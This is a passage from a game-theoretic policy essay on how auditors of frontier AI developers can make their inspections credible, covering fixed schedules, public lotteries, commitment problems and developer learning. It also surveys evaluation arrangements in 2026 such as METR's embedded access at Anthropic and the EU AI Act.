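The penalty for a wrong answer does not appear in this formula, so making it harsher does not change the share of honest answers. With a reward of 1 for a catch, a checking cost of 0.1 and a false-alarm cost of 0.2, 75% of answers are honest. Raising the reward to 4 increases this to 93%.

This suggests paying an auditor for each violation it finds. In the game above, a bounty of 1 per catch would cut the violation rate from 10% to 5%. But if an auditor can commit to a policy, a large enough bounty would give it a reason to announce one that encourages violations, like the fine-funded inspector described at the start. Bounties are therefore a remedy for an auditor that has no other way to commit.

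### Why fixed dates are easier to keep

An auditor and a developer that deal with each other for years have more to lose than the cost of one inspection. Wagner and Knoepfle study what an auditor can achieve when only this relationship holds it to its policy. In their model, a developer complies when its safety systems are sound, which depends on care and chance, as in Varas and colleagues' model. The developer always knows the condition of its systems and reports it to the auditor. Either side can end the relationship, and what the developer would lose by leaving limits how severely the auditor can punish it.

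In its best equilibrium, the auditor inspects at fixed intervals as long as the developer reports that it is complying. If the developer admits a breach, it pays a fine and the auditor stops inspecting until the developer reports that it has fixed the problem. The fine is larger for a late admission, so the developer doesn't gain by hiding a breach and hoping to fix it before the next inspection.

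Random dates don't help this auditor because the developer cannot tell a skipped inspection from an ordinary gap, so the auditor would keep putting inspections off. It would be willing to randomise only if inspecting today were worth as much to it as inspecting later, and then it could always inspect on the earliest possible date without losing anything. With fixed dates, the developer notices a missed inspection at once, concludes that the auditor has stopped paying attention, and stops taking care. The auditor inspects on schedule to avoid this.

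Fixed dates can require many more inspections, however. Suppose care costs the developer 1 per quarter and always keeps it in compliance, its condition can change about once a quarter, the discount rate is 0.1, and the harshest punishment leaves the developer with a payoff of −20. By Wagner and Knoepfle's formulas, an auditor using fixed dates must inspect every 27 weeks. If it could commit to a constant hazard rate, it would need to inspect only every 106 weeks on average, about a quarter as often. Without commitment, the auditor keeps to the fixed dates only if each quarter of compliance is worth to it at least half the cost of an inspection.

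The equilibrium also depends on evidence of a violation lasting beyond the run in which it occurs. If each inspection uncovered only violations in the current run, an auditor that had to be predictable would need to inspect every run. When c is 3, that is four times as many inspections as an auditor with commitment would need.

Wagner and Knoepfle apply their result to the US board that oversees company auditors, which announced in 2020 that it would choose more of its inspections at random. They warn that this change could weaken oversight in the long run, because the board was also loosening its reporting standards and outsiders would find it harder to see whether it was still vigilant.

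### Committing to consequences rather than inspections

An auditor may be able to bind itself in one respect but not another. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, separates the promise to inspect from the promise about what happens afterwards. In the paper's model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm without knowing the strictest limit the firm could bear without shutting down. The firm reports that limit, and the regulator can pay to check the report. The model has only one round, so it concerns which firms to inspect rather than when.

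If the regulator can commit to both its limits and its inspections, it inspects some firms at random and rewards those that told the truth with a looser limit than it would otherwise choose. This reward is hard to promise credibly, because once the regulator knows what the firm can bear, it would rather impose the strictest limit the firm will accept. If the regulator can commit to only one of the two, or to neither, then in its preferred equilibrium it inspects each type of firm either always or never.

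If the regulator can commit only to its limits or only to its inspections, committing to the limits is at least as good, and sometimes better. The regulator can announce that any firm whose report calls for an inspection will face an impossibly strict limit until the inspection takes place. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and keeping the firm in business under a suitable limit is worth 3 to the regulator. Inspecting then yields a net 2, while skipping the inspection yields 0 because the firm shuts down, so the regulator will inspect even without having committed to it.

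The corresponding rule for AI would bar a developer from releasing a model until the auditor has inspected it. Skipping the inspection would then block the release. This would make the inspection credible if the auditor is part of a government that wants the model's benefits, or if it would take the blame for the delay. An auditor that cared only about safety might be happy to leave the model blocked.

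Committing only to inspections can fail in practice. Ahmadzadeh gives the example of the European Union's carbon market in its pilot phase from 2005 to 2007. Accredited auditors had to check each plant's emissions, and the inspections took place. But governments gave in to industry and handed out too many free permits, so the carbon price fell almost to zero and the inspection results had few consequences.

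### When the auditor wants to learn

The desire to learn can also give an auditor a reason to keep monitoring. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* assumes that the auditor cannot commit to future monitoring. Opportunities for violations come and go as hidden conditions change, and the auditor learns about these conditions only by catching violations. An auditor that monitors only when the expected harm justifies the immediate cost loses as much as one that ignores its past findings, and a larger penalty doesn't reduce violations, just as in the simple game.

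An auditor that also values what it will learn keeps monitoring when the risk looks low, since otherwise it wouldn't notice if the risk increased. Potential violators expect this and violate less often. Larger penalties then reduce violations again.

The benefit disappears if the violators can see the same findings as the auditor, because they can then adjust their behavior to what the auditor believes. The model has a large population whose members rarely have a chance to violate and don't know what the auditor has found. But a frontier developer knows about every inspection of its own runs and usually hears the result, so the auditor's only private information would be what it had learned at other companies. Still, an evaluator that studies dangerous abilities for research has a reason to inspect even when it expects the developer to comply, which makes its inspections more credible than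 those of an agency that only checks for compliance.

### History-dependent policies need the most commitment

An auditor that inspects with a constant probability has the same incentive to skip an inspection on every run, and skipping saves it at most the cost of that inspection. A history-dependent policy can give the auditor more to gain by deviating.

In Solan and Zhao's scheme, permanent inspection after one offence takes 10 discounted inspections when the discount factor is 0.9, compared with 5.9 for the milder punishment described earlier. The extra 4.1 inspections only carry out a threat that has already failed to deter the offence. The auditor would therefore want to forgive the developer, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear from being caught.

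The promised reward is even harder to honour, because the auditor must stay away in a quarter when it knows that the developer will violate. If an inspection could stop the violation, breaking the promise would save the auditor 1 − k, or 0.9 when k is 0.1, compared with only 0.1 from skipping an inspection under a constant policy. A public agency would also have to explain why it deliberately did not inspect. If the developer doubts that the reward will come, it has no reason to comply while it waits.

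An auditor also has more difficulty building a reputation for carrying out permanent punishments than for following a constant policy. An auditor that inspects one run in four shows every year that it is following its announced policy. A permanent punishment that works as a deterrent is never used, so developers never see whether the auditor would carry it out or back down.

This argument applies only to some policies that depend on a developer's record. An auditor that rewards a good record with fewer inspections saves money by keeping its promise. Returning to frequent inspections after a violation is harder to commit to because it is expensive, though a one-year return is easier to sustain than a permanent one. Withdrawing a government contract may also cost the auditor little, while banning a popular model would hurt the public, which makes the threat of a ban less credible.

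Weak commitment therefore counts against some stationary policies as well as some time-dependent ones. Elaborate rewards and punishments are hard to commit to, but so is a constant hazard rate if nobody can check that the auditor is following it. If evidence lasts, the easiest policy to keep is a calendar of fixed dates, which is time-dependent.

### How an auditor could bind itself

Legislators can take some of these choices away from the auditor. A law can set a minimum number of inspections, as the 15-month limit does for US nursing homes, or make a penalty automatic. But such a law may achieve little if legislators don't fund its enforcement. Ahmadzadeh points out that the US Environmental Protection Agency can't credibly promise to audit a fixed share of firms, because Congress sets its enforcement budget every year and each new administration changes its priorities. A court would also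 find it hard to tell whether an agency had broken a promise to inspect at random.

A budget that the auditor can spend only on inspections directly reduces its temptation to skip them. In the simple game, the violation rate equals the auditor's cost of inspecting. If the budget covered 90% of that cost, the rate would fall from 10% to 1%. The budget has to be out of reach of the auditor's other departments and the developer.

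Another option is to let one body choose the inspections and another carry them out. Wagner and Knoepfle describe German banking supervision, where the European Central Bank or the national supervisor schedules audits and the Bundesbank performs them. The body that decides doesn't bear the cost, so it has no reason to skip an audit. Handing the whole job to an outside agency would not have this effect, since that agency would face the same temptation to skip audits. Paying an agency for each inspection works only if the payment matches the cost, because the agency will skip inspections if paid too little and carry out too many if paid too much.

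An auditor of many firms can inspect a fixed number of them at a time and publish the results. Each firm still faces random inspections, but everyone can see whether the total has fallen. Wagner and Knoepfle expect this to be much harder in an industry with only a few large companies, such as aircraft manufacturing. Frontier AI is such an industry, but the method could still work if runs keep to a common calendar. If four developers each carried out one run a quarter, an auditor could draw lots and inspect exactly one of them every quarter. Each developer would face a 25% chance of inspection, and a missing inspection would be obvious. The auditor would again have to keep the result of the draw secret until the runs were over.

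A public lottery could make even a single developer's inspections verifiable. Wagner and Knoepfle agree that such a lottery would let an auditor use random dates without commitment, but think it implausible that a regulator and a firm would go to the trouble. With the hashes described in the previous section, it would take little trouble:

1. Before a run, the auditor picks a long secret number at random and publishes its hash.
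2. The developer announces a number of its own.
3. The auditor adds the two numbers and inspects the run if the sum is divisible by four.
4. After the run, the auditor reveals its number, and anyone can check that it matches the hash and that the auditor inspected when it should have.

The auditor cannot steer the result because it had to fix its secret number first, and the developer cannot predict the result without knowing that number. A skipped inspection comes to light after one run, so the auditor's reputation can support random inspections just as it can support fixed dates. But the lottery proves only that an inspection took place, so an auditor that wanted to save effort could still inspect carelessly.

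### What existing arrangements promise

In all these models, the auditor decides whether to inspect and the developer cannot refuse, but the main arrangements at AI companies in late 2026 depend on the developer's consent.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI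 Tools* (2026).

This power affected the first results. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

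That right partly serves the purpose of a fixed inspection date, because it makes interference visible. Readers can compare reports over time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. But readers who learn that evidence is missing still can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

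METR designed the spring exercise to be repeated periodically rather than before each release. This is close to the fixed calendar that Wagner and Knoepfle recommend for an auditor that cannot bind itself to its policy. But repeating the exercise is only an intention, and each round depends on the companies taking part again.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it evaluates. Anthropic's power to revoke that authority matters most here because it reverses the roles in the game. An auditor that the developer can dismiss is not really the leader, whatever policy it announces. Ending the access would hurt Anthropic, since it made the commitment publicly and everyone would notice, but the size of that harm also limits what the auditor can threaten.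 In the numerical example for Wagner and Knoepfle's model, complying forever reduces the developer's payoff by 10 in total, and no inspection schedule works unless leaving would reduce it by more than 11.

Funding is a further weakness. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside, and Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, but an expected investment is not a reserved budget. Anthropic also acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

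OpenAI has similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Having four assessors would make it harder for OpenAI to end all outside scrutiny without attracting attention, although a narrow scope could still keep any one of them away from a particular run.

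The US government's arrangements are also mostly voluntary. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the government nevertheless used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models for a few weeks. The government can therefore impose heavy penalties, but it has not bound itself to a rule for when it will impose them. A later president could also rewrite the order without Congress.

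The European Union comes closest to the formal inspection models, because its AI Office does not need the developer's consent. Under the AI Act, the Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate serious risks across the Union, or if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require any particular number of evaluations, so an Office that was short of staff or under political pressure could legally carry out none.

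California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and informs the state. The law does not require independent audits, so the only regular schedule it sets is for the developer's own reports.

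| Arrangement | Who controls how often audits happen | Who controls their scope | Who controls publication | Is there a binding schedule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, while Anthropic continues its access | Anthropic, through the access it gives | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI and each assessor | OpenAI and each assessor | The assessor, subject to redactions and requests for delay | No |
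| US voluntary framework | The government and participating developers | The government and participating developers | The government | No, only a limit on early access before a release |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | The AI Office, within the Act | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | No |
| California's 2025 law | Nobody, since it requires no audits | The developer, for its own assessments | The developer, for its framework | Only for the developer's reports |

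None of these auditors has committed itself to an inspection policy as the models require. The AI Office could come close without a new law by publishing a minimum number of evaluations per year and each developer's odds of being evaluated. METR and OpenAI's assessors could use the lottery to choose which runs, logs or decisions to examine, and publish how many checks they had made. They would first need their hosts to agree not to redact the number, the dates or the results of the draws.

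## What if the developer cannot see the policy or does not best-respond?

Even if an auditor follows the policy it committed to, it deters only a developer that knows the policy and responds sensibly to it. The developer may never see the policy, may have to guess it from a short record of inspections, or may know it exactly and still not choose its best response.

### If the developer never sees the policy

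Korzhyk and colleagues asked what a defender should do when it doesn't know whether the attacker has watched its patrols. In their security games, the attacker picks one target, and protecting that target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. For example, say an auditor can inspect only one of two projects. The developer gains 2 by skipping the tests on project A or 1 by skipping them on project B, but gains nothing if the auditor inspects the project it chose. If the auditor inspects A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, the developer's expected gain is 2/3 on either project. Any other split raises the expected gain on one of them.

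Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side sees the other's choice, the defender always minimises the attacker's best payoff in this way. A defender that announces its policy might depart from this to steer the attacker towards a less harmful target. But if a patrol that can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group, the defender gains nothing by doing so, and every optimal commitment is also a Nash strategy. This is because if a commitment left the attacker better off than necessary, the defender could protect all the most tempting targets slightly better, while keeping them the most tempting, and lose less from the same attack.

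Air marshal schedules break the condition because marshals have to fly complete tours. In one example, a single patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. An attack on target 2 is much worse for the defender than one on target 1, but if the patrol always covers that pair, the attacker prefers target 2. A defender that announces its policy therefore covers each pair half the time, and the attacker chooses target 1. If the attacker can't see the policy, the defender always covers targets 1 and 2, because targets 3 and 4 are never worth attacking, and the attacker chooses target 2.

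The result can also fail when the attacker can hit several targets at once. This is a greater concern for AI audits because a developer can break rules on several projects. Another of the paper's examples, in auditing terms, has three projects, one inspection and a developer that breaks rules on two of the projects.

| Project | Auditor's loss from a violation, inspected / not inspected | Developer's gain, inspected / not inspected |
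|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 11 | 1 / 3 |
| B | 0 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
| C | 0 / 3 | 0 / 2 |

An auditor that announces its policy inspects A with probability 2/3 and the others with probability 1/6 each. This makes all three projects equally attractive to the developer, which chooses B and C under the favourable tie-break, and the auditor loses 5. If the developer can't see the policy, inspecting A doesn't discourage a violation there and reduces the damage by only 1, so the auditor never inspects A. The developer always violates there, and the auditor loses 12.5.

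An auditor should still use the first policy if there is more than about a 4% chance that the developer sees it. The policy saves the auditor 7.5 if the developer sees it, and raises the auditor's loss from 12.5 to 12.83 if the developer doesn't see it and behaves as in the Nash equilibrium.

Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. When the attacker could hit only one target, the optimal commitment was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, even without their condition. With two or three simultaneous attacks, this happened much more often.

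When the developer chooses only between complying and violating, the auditor inspects with the same probability whether or not it can commit to a policy, provided that catching a violation reduces the harm. Whether the developer can see the policy therefore affects the auditor's gains more than its optimal inspection rate.

A history-dependent policy loses more when the developer can't see it. In Conitzer's licence game, a developer does its tests only if it expects to lose its licence for skipping them. Testing and skipping are both Nash equilibrium outcomes, because withdrawing the licence doesn't lower the auditor's payoff. If the auditor plans to punish but the developer expects leniency, the threat doesn't deter skipping and the auditor loses 100, so an auditor should never keep such a threat secret.

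### If the developer has to infer the policy

A developer may see only which runs the auditor inspected. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied a follower that knows the leader uses fixed odds, estimates them from a limited number of past rounds, and best-responds to the estimate. They proved that an optimal commitment that randomises usually loses part of its value under any finite number of observations. The loss does not disappear as the number grows, because the commitment sits at the point where the follower switches from one response to another, and even a tiny error in the estimate can lead it to choose the response that is worse for the leader.

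With c = 3, the threshold is one quarter. Suppose the developer complies if the auditor inspected at least a quarter of the runs it has seen, including those of other companies.

| Past runs seen | Chance that the developer violates if the auditor inspects with probability 0.25 | Inspection probability that reduces this chance to about 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 0.40 |
| 100 | 46% | 0.32 |
| 400 | 48% | 0.285 |

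A longer record reduces the safety margin that the auditor needs, from 0.15 after 20 runs to 0.035 after 400, but it doesn't help at exactly the threshold. Muthukumar and Sahai construct such margins for games with many actions and show that the leader's payoff approaches the full commitment value as the record grows. In their simulated security games, the remaining gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations.

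Inspecting with a margin above the threshold saves the auditor more than the extra inspections cost. If an inspection costs 0.1, an undetected violation costs 1, and the developer has seen 20 runs, an auditor who inspects at the threshold expects to lose 0.34 per run. The best inspection probability is about one half, twice the threshold, and reduces the expected loss to 0.05 per run.

The developer's earlier expectations matter too. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model fish vendors as starting with a belief about the chance of a visit and updating it by Bayes' rule. Suppose a developer used to lax oversight starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one inspection in ten runs. After N more runs with Y inspections, it estimates the probability of inspection as (1 + Y)/(10 + N). If the auditor inspects a quarter of the runs, this estimate never reaches one quarter. If the auditor inspects 30%,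 the estimate reaches one quarter after 30 runs, and at 40% it does so after ten. A new auditor should therefore inspect more at the start, unless the developer trusts its announcement.

An auditor might gain from being misread, since a developer could also overestimate the risk. Muthukumar and Sahai show that this can happen. In one zero-sum game, a commitment gives the leader 0.5 if the follower observes it perfectly, but 0.75 if the follower has seen a single round. They also prove that the most a leader can gain this way shrinks as the follower observes more rounds. In zero-sum games, misreading never hurts the leader, so no margin is needed. The problem also doesn't arise if the best commitment doesn't randomise, as when an auditor inspects every model before release.

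*Pure or Unstable*, which proved that optimal commitments that randomise almost always depend on a favourable tie-break, also shows that the leader's loss from an unfavourable tie-break is rarely small. Bulinski and colleagues draw the leader's payoffs at random between −W and W. The probability that the best commitment randomises and that the follower's other best responses reduce the leader's payoff by at most Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W. If the follower's payoffs are random too, the best commitment is almost surely stable when it doesn't randomise.

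These theorems concern randomly drawn payoffs, and an inspection game's payoffs are not random, but the same thing happens at the deterrence threshold. The developer is indifferent there, and if it breaks the tie by violating, the auditor bears the full loss from a violation. Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods that allow for a follower accepting slightly less than its best payoff. If the developer might violate whenever doing so lowers its payoff by less than s, the auditor needs p ≥ (1 + s)/(1 + c). With c = 3 and s = 0.1, this is 0.275.

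### Are changing policies harder to infer?

A policy with more separate probabilities should take longer to learn. Muthukumar and Sahai's guarantee supports this, because the number of observations it needs grows with the number of independent quantities in the leader's policy. Suppose a developer has seen 20 runs of ten stages each. If the auditor inspects every stage with the same probability of one quarter, the developer has 200 observations of one number and can estimate it with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. If each stage could have its own probability, the developer has 20 observations of each, and the typical error is about 10 points. Experience may never reveal how a policy reacts to violations, because the auditor never has to use a punishment that deters them.

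The field evidence is less direct. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that vendors adapted more easily to visits on a predictable schedule, but that schedule is also a non-stationary policy, and vendors learned it because it was simple. In their model, vendors have to learn the chance of a visit even though it is constant. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether changing the odds makes a policy harder to infer.

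An auditor that wants to deter is mostly worse off when its policy is hard to infer. It should publish any rule that depends on dates or findings and keep only the individual draws secret, as in Burnat and Davidson's test with private dates. The public lottery described earlier would let the developer verify the odds instead of estimating them.

### If the developer learns from experience

Some developers may repeat what has worked instead of calculating a best response. Computer scientists study such behaviour with *no-regret* algorithms. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned per round by always using its best single action. A no-regret algorithm makes regret shrink towards zero, whatever the other player does.

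In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved under mild assumptions that a leader can earn almost its full commitment value per round against any no-regret learner by repeating a fixed policy with a small safety margin. They also proved that if the learner has just two actions, no policy can do better in the long run, even one that changes over time or reacts to the learner.

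Suppose a developer with c = 3 adds up what violating would have earned on past runs and violates once the total is positive. An auditor could try to exploit this long memory by inspecting half of the first 100 runs and then stopping. After those 100 runs, violating would have earned 50 − 150 = −100. Each uninspected run adds 1, so the developer complies for about 100 more runs and then starts to violate. By then the auditor has inspected 50 of 200 compliant runs, or one quarter.

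With three actions, a changing policy can do better. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains a game with the following payoffs, where the leader's comes first and ε is a small positive number:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed policy earns the leader more than 0. Suppose the leader instead plays Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second. A *mean-based* learner, which favours whatever has earned most so far, plays Left during the first half. When the leader switches, Left soon loses its small lead. Middle would now be best, but its total is still very low from the first half, so the learner plays Right. The leader earns 2 per round for almost half the game, or nearly 1 per round overall.

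A developer that can hide violations has three actions, since it can also comply or violate openly. In principle, an auditor could therefore gain from a time-dependent policy against a mean-based developer. According to Deng and colleagues, each action's total payoff so far is essentially enough to predict such a learner's next action, so the auditor can treat these totals as the state. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) adds that the most profitable path may pass through states that a repeated commitment would never reach. Finding the best long-run policy is NP-hard in general, as *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) notes.

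This is a weak reason for an auditor to change its policy over time. It applies only if the developer weights old and new experience equally and ignores the published rule. Hartline explains that *no-swap-regret* learners resist this kind of manipulation because they keep a separate record for each action of what would have done better when they used it. In the game above, such a learner would start a new record when it switched to Right and quickly notice that Middle was better. Deng and colleagues prove that no leader can get more than its commitment value from these learners in the long run.

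Learning is also slow relative to how often developers do training runs. For a standard algorithm with two actions and payoffs between −3 and 1, Hartline's formula guarantees an average regret of at most 0.67 after 100 runs, which would take 25 years at four runs a year. This bound is two thirds of the gain from an undetected violation, so it is too weak to predict much about frontier runs. It is more useful for decisions that staff make every day, such as whether to log an experiment.

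### If the developer gives little weight to the future

These learning models measure only what each action earns in its own round, so they leave out the future rewards and punishments that history-dependent policies rely on. Solan and Zhao's scheme for two developers would fail if the developers learned this way. With c = 0.7, both violate in the first quarter, because only the promised reward would have deterred them, and the auditor catches one of them. The auditor must then inspect that developer every quarter, which leaves the other free to violate forever. With the auditor's discount factor at 0.9, the result is 11 discounted violations, compared with 0.36 if both developers look ahead and 10 under fixed probabilities.

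Impatience has a similar but smaller effect. In the earlier example, where good standing was worth 0.5 per run and c = 0.7, inspecting with probability 0.16 was enough when the discount factor was 0.9. The required probability rises to 0.35 if the discount factor is 0.7, 0.45 if it is 0.5, and 0.59 if the developer cares only about the current run. In that last case a stationary policy is best, as it was in the stochastic games with a short-sighted follower. A company that is short of money or close to overtaking a competitor may become much less patient just when violating is most tempting.

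A patient developer can cause the opposite problem by exploiting an auditor that adapts. *Responding to Promises* (2024) mentions research on followers that depart from their best response to mislead a leader that is learning about them. Suppose the auditor doesn't know whether c is 1.5 or 3, so the threshold may be 0.4 or 0.25. The auditor starts at 0.4 and drops to 0.25 after ten clean inspections. A developer with c = 1.5 can comply until the auditor relaxes, and then gain 0.375 per run by violating.

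If the auditor instead starts at 0.25 and moves to 0.4 after catching a violation, this developer violates about four times before the auditor learns the truth. Starting lower saves inspections if c turns out to be 3, but that may not justify four violations of a rule about dangerous models. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert and Dawkins, 2025) shows that a leader can still gain on average by learning about a fully strategic follower whose aims are unknown. Adapting to a developer's record may therefore work, but the auditor should allow for developers that behave well to earn weaker oversight.

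### If the developer misjudges the risk

People may know the odds and still misperceive them. Muthukumar and Sahai mention earlier work on security games in which the attacker's estimate is pulled towards treating all the defender's options as equally likely. If a developer gives this even split a weight of 30%, it perceives an inspection probability of p as 0.15 + 0.7p. Rare inspections then seem more likely than they are, and frequent ones less likely. With c = 3, this bias helps the auditor, who needs an inspection probability of only 0.14 rather than 0.25. With c = 0.7, the auditor needs 0.63 rather than 0.59.

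History-dependent policies give developers more to misjudge. To respond correctly, a developer has to estimate the current chance of an inspection, the chance of further inspections after a violation, and the value of what it would lose. An error in any of these estimates can undo the deterrence. Under a constant inspection probability with a fixed fine, the developer needs to know only that probability and the fine.

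### If the developer is several teams

A company may best-respond as a whole while the people who run its tests do not. Suppose skipping the tests saves a team 1 by letting it finish earlier, and the company would be fined 3 if caught, but only a third of the fine would come out of the team's budget. Then c is 1 for the team, so the auditor must inspect with probability one half rather than one quarter to deter the team from skipping.

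Staff turnover further weakens the effect of future penalties. Take the earlier example with c = 0.7 and a benefit of 0.5 per run from good standing, and suppose the manager who decides has a 20% chance of leaving before the next run. The manager's discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the required inspection probability rises from 0.16 to 0.33. The auditor could reduce the problem by requiring the company to hold a named executive responsible even after they change jobs, or to pass fines on to the teams concerned.

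If each team decides for itself, several may violate at once. This may put the auditor in the multiple-attack case, where an optimal commitment is less likely to be a Nash strategy, so it matters more that every team has seen the policy.

An auditor that doesn't know how far ahead the developer looks can still use history to add a safety margin. Suppose c is 3 and the auditor inspects with probability 0.3, slightly above the single-run threshold. This deters even a developer that cares only about the current run. If good standing is also worth 0.5 per run, the expected loss from violating rises from 0.2 to 1.55 for a patient developer with a discount factor of 0.9. To create the same margin without using history, the auditor would have to inspect with probability 0.64.
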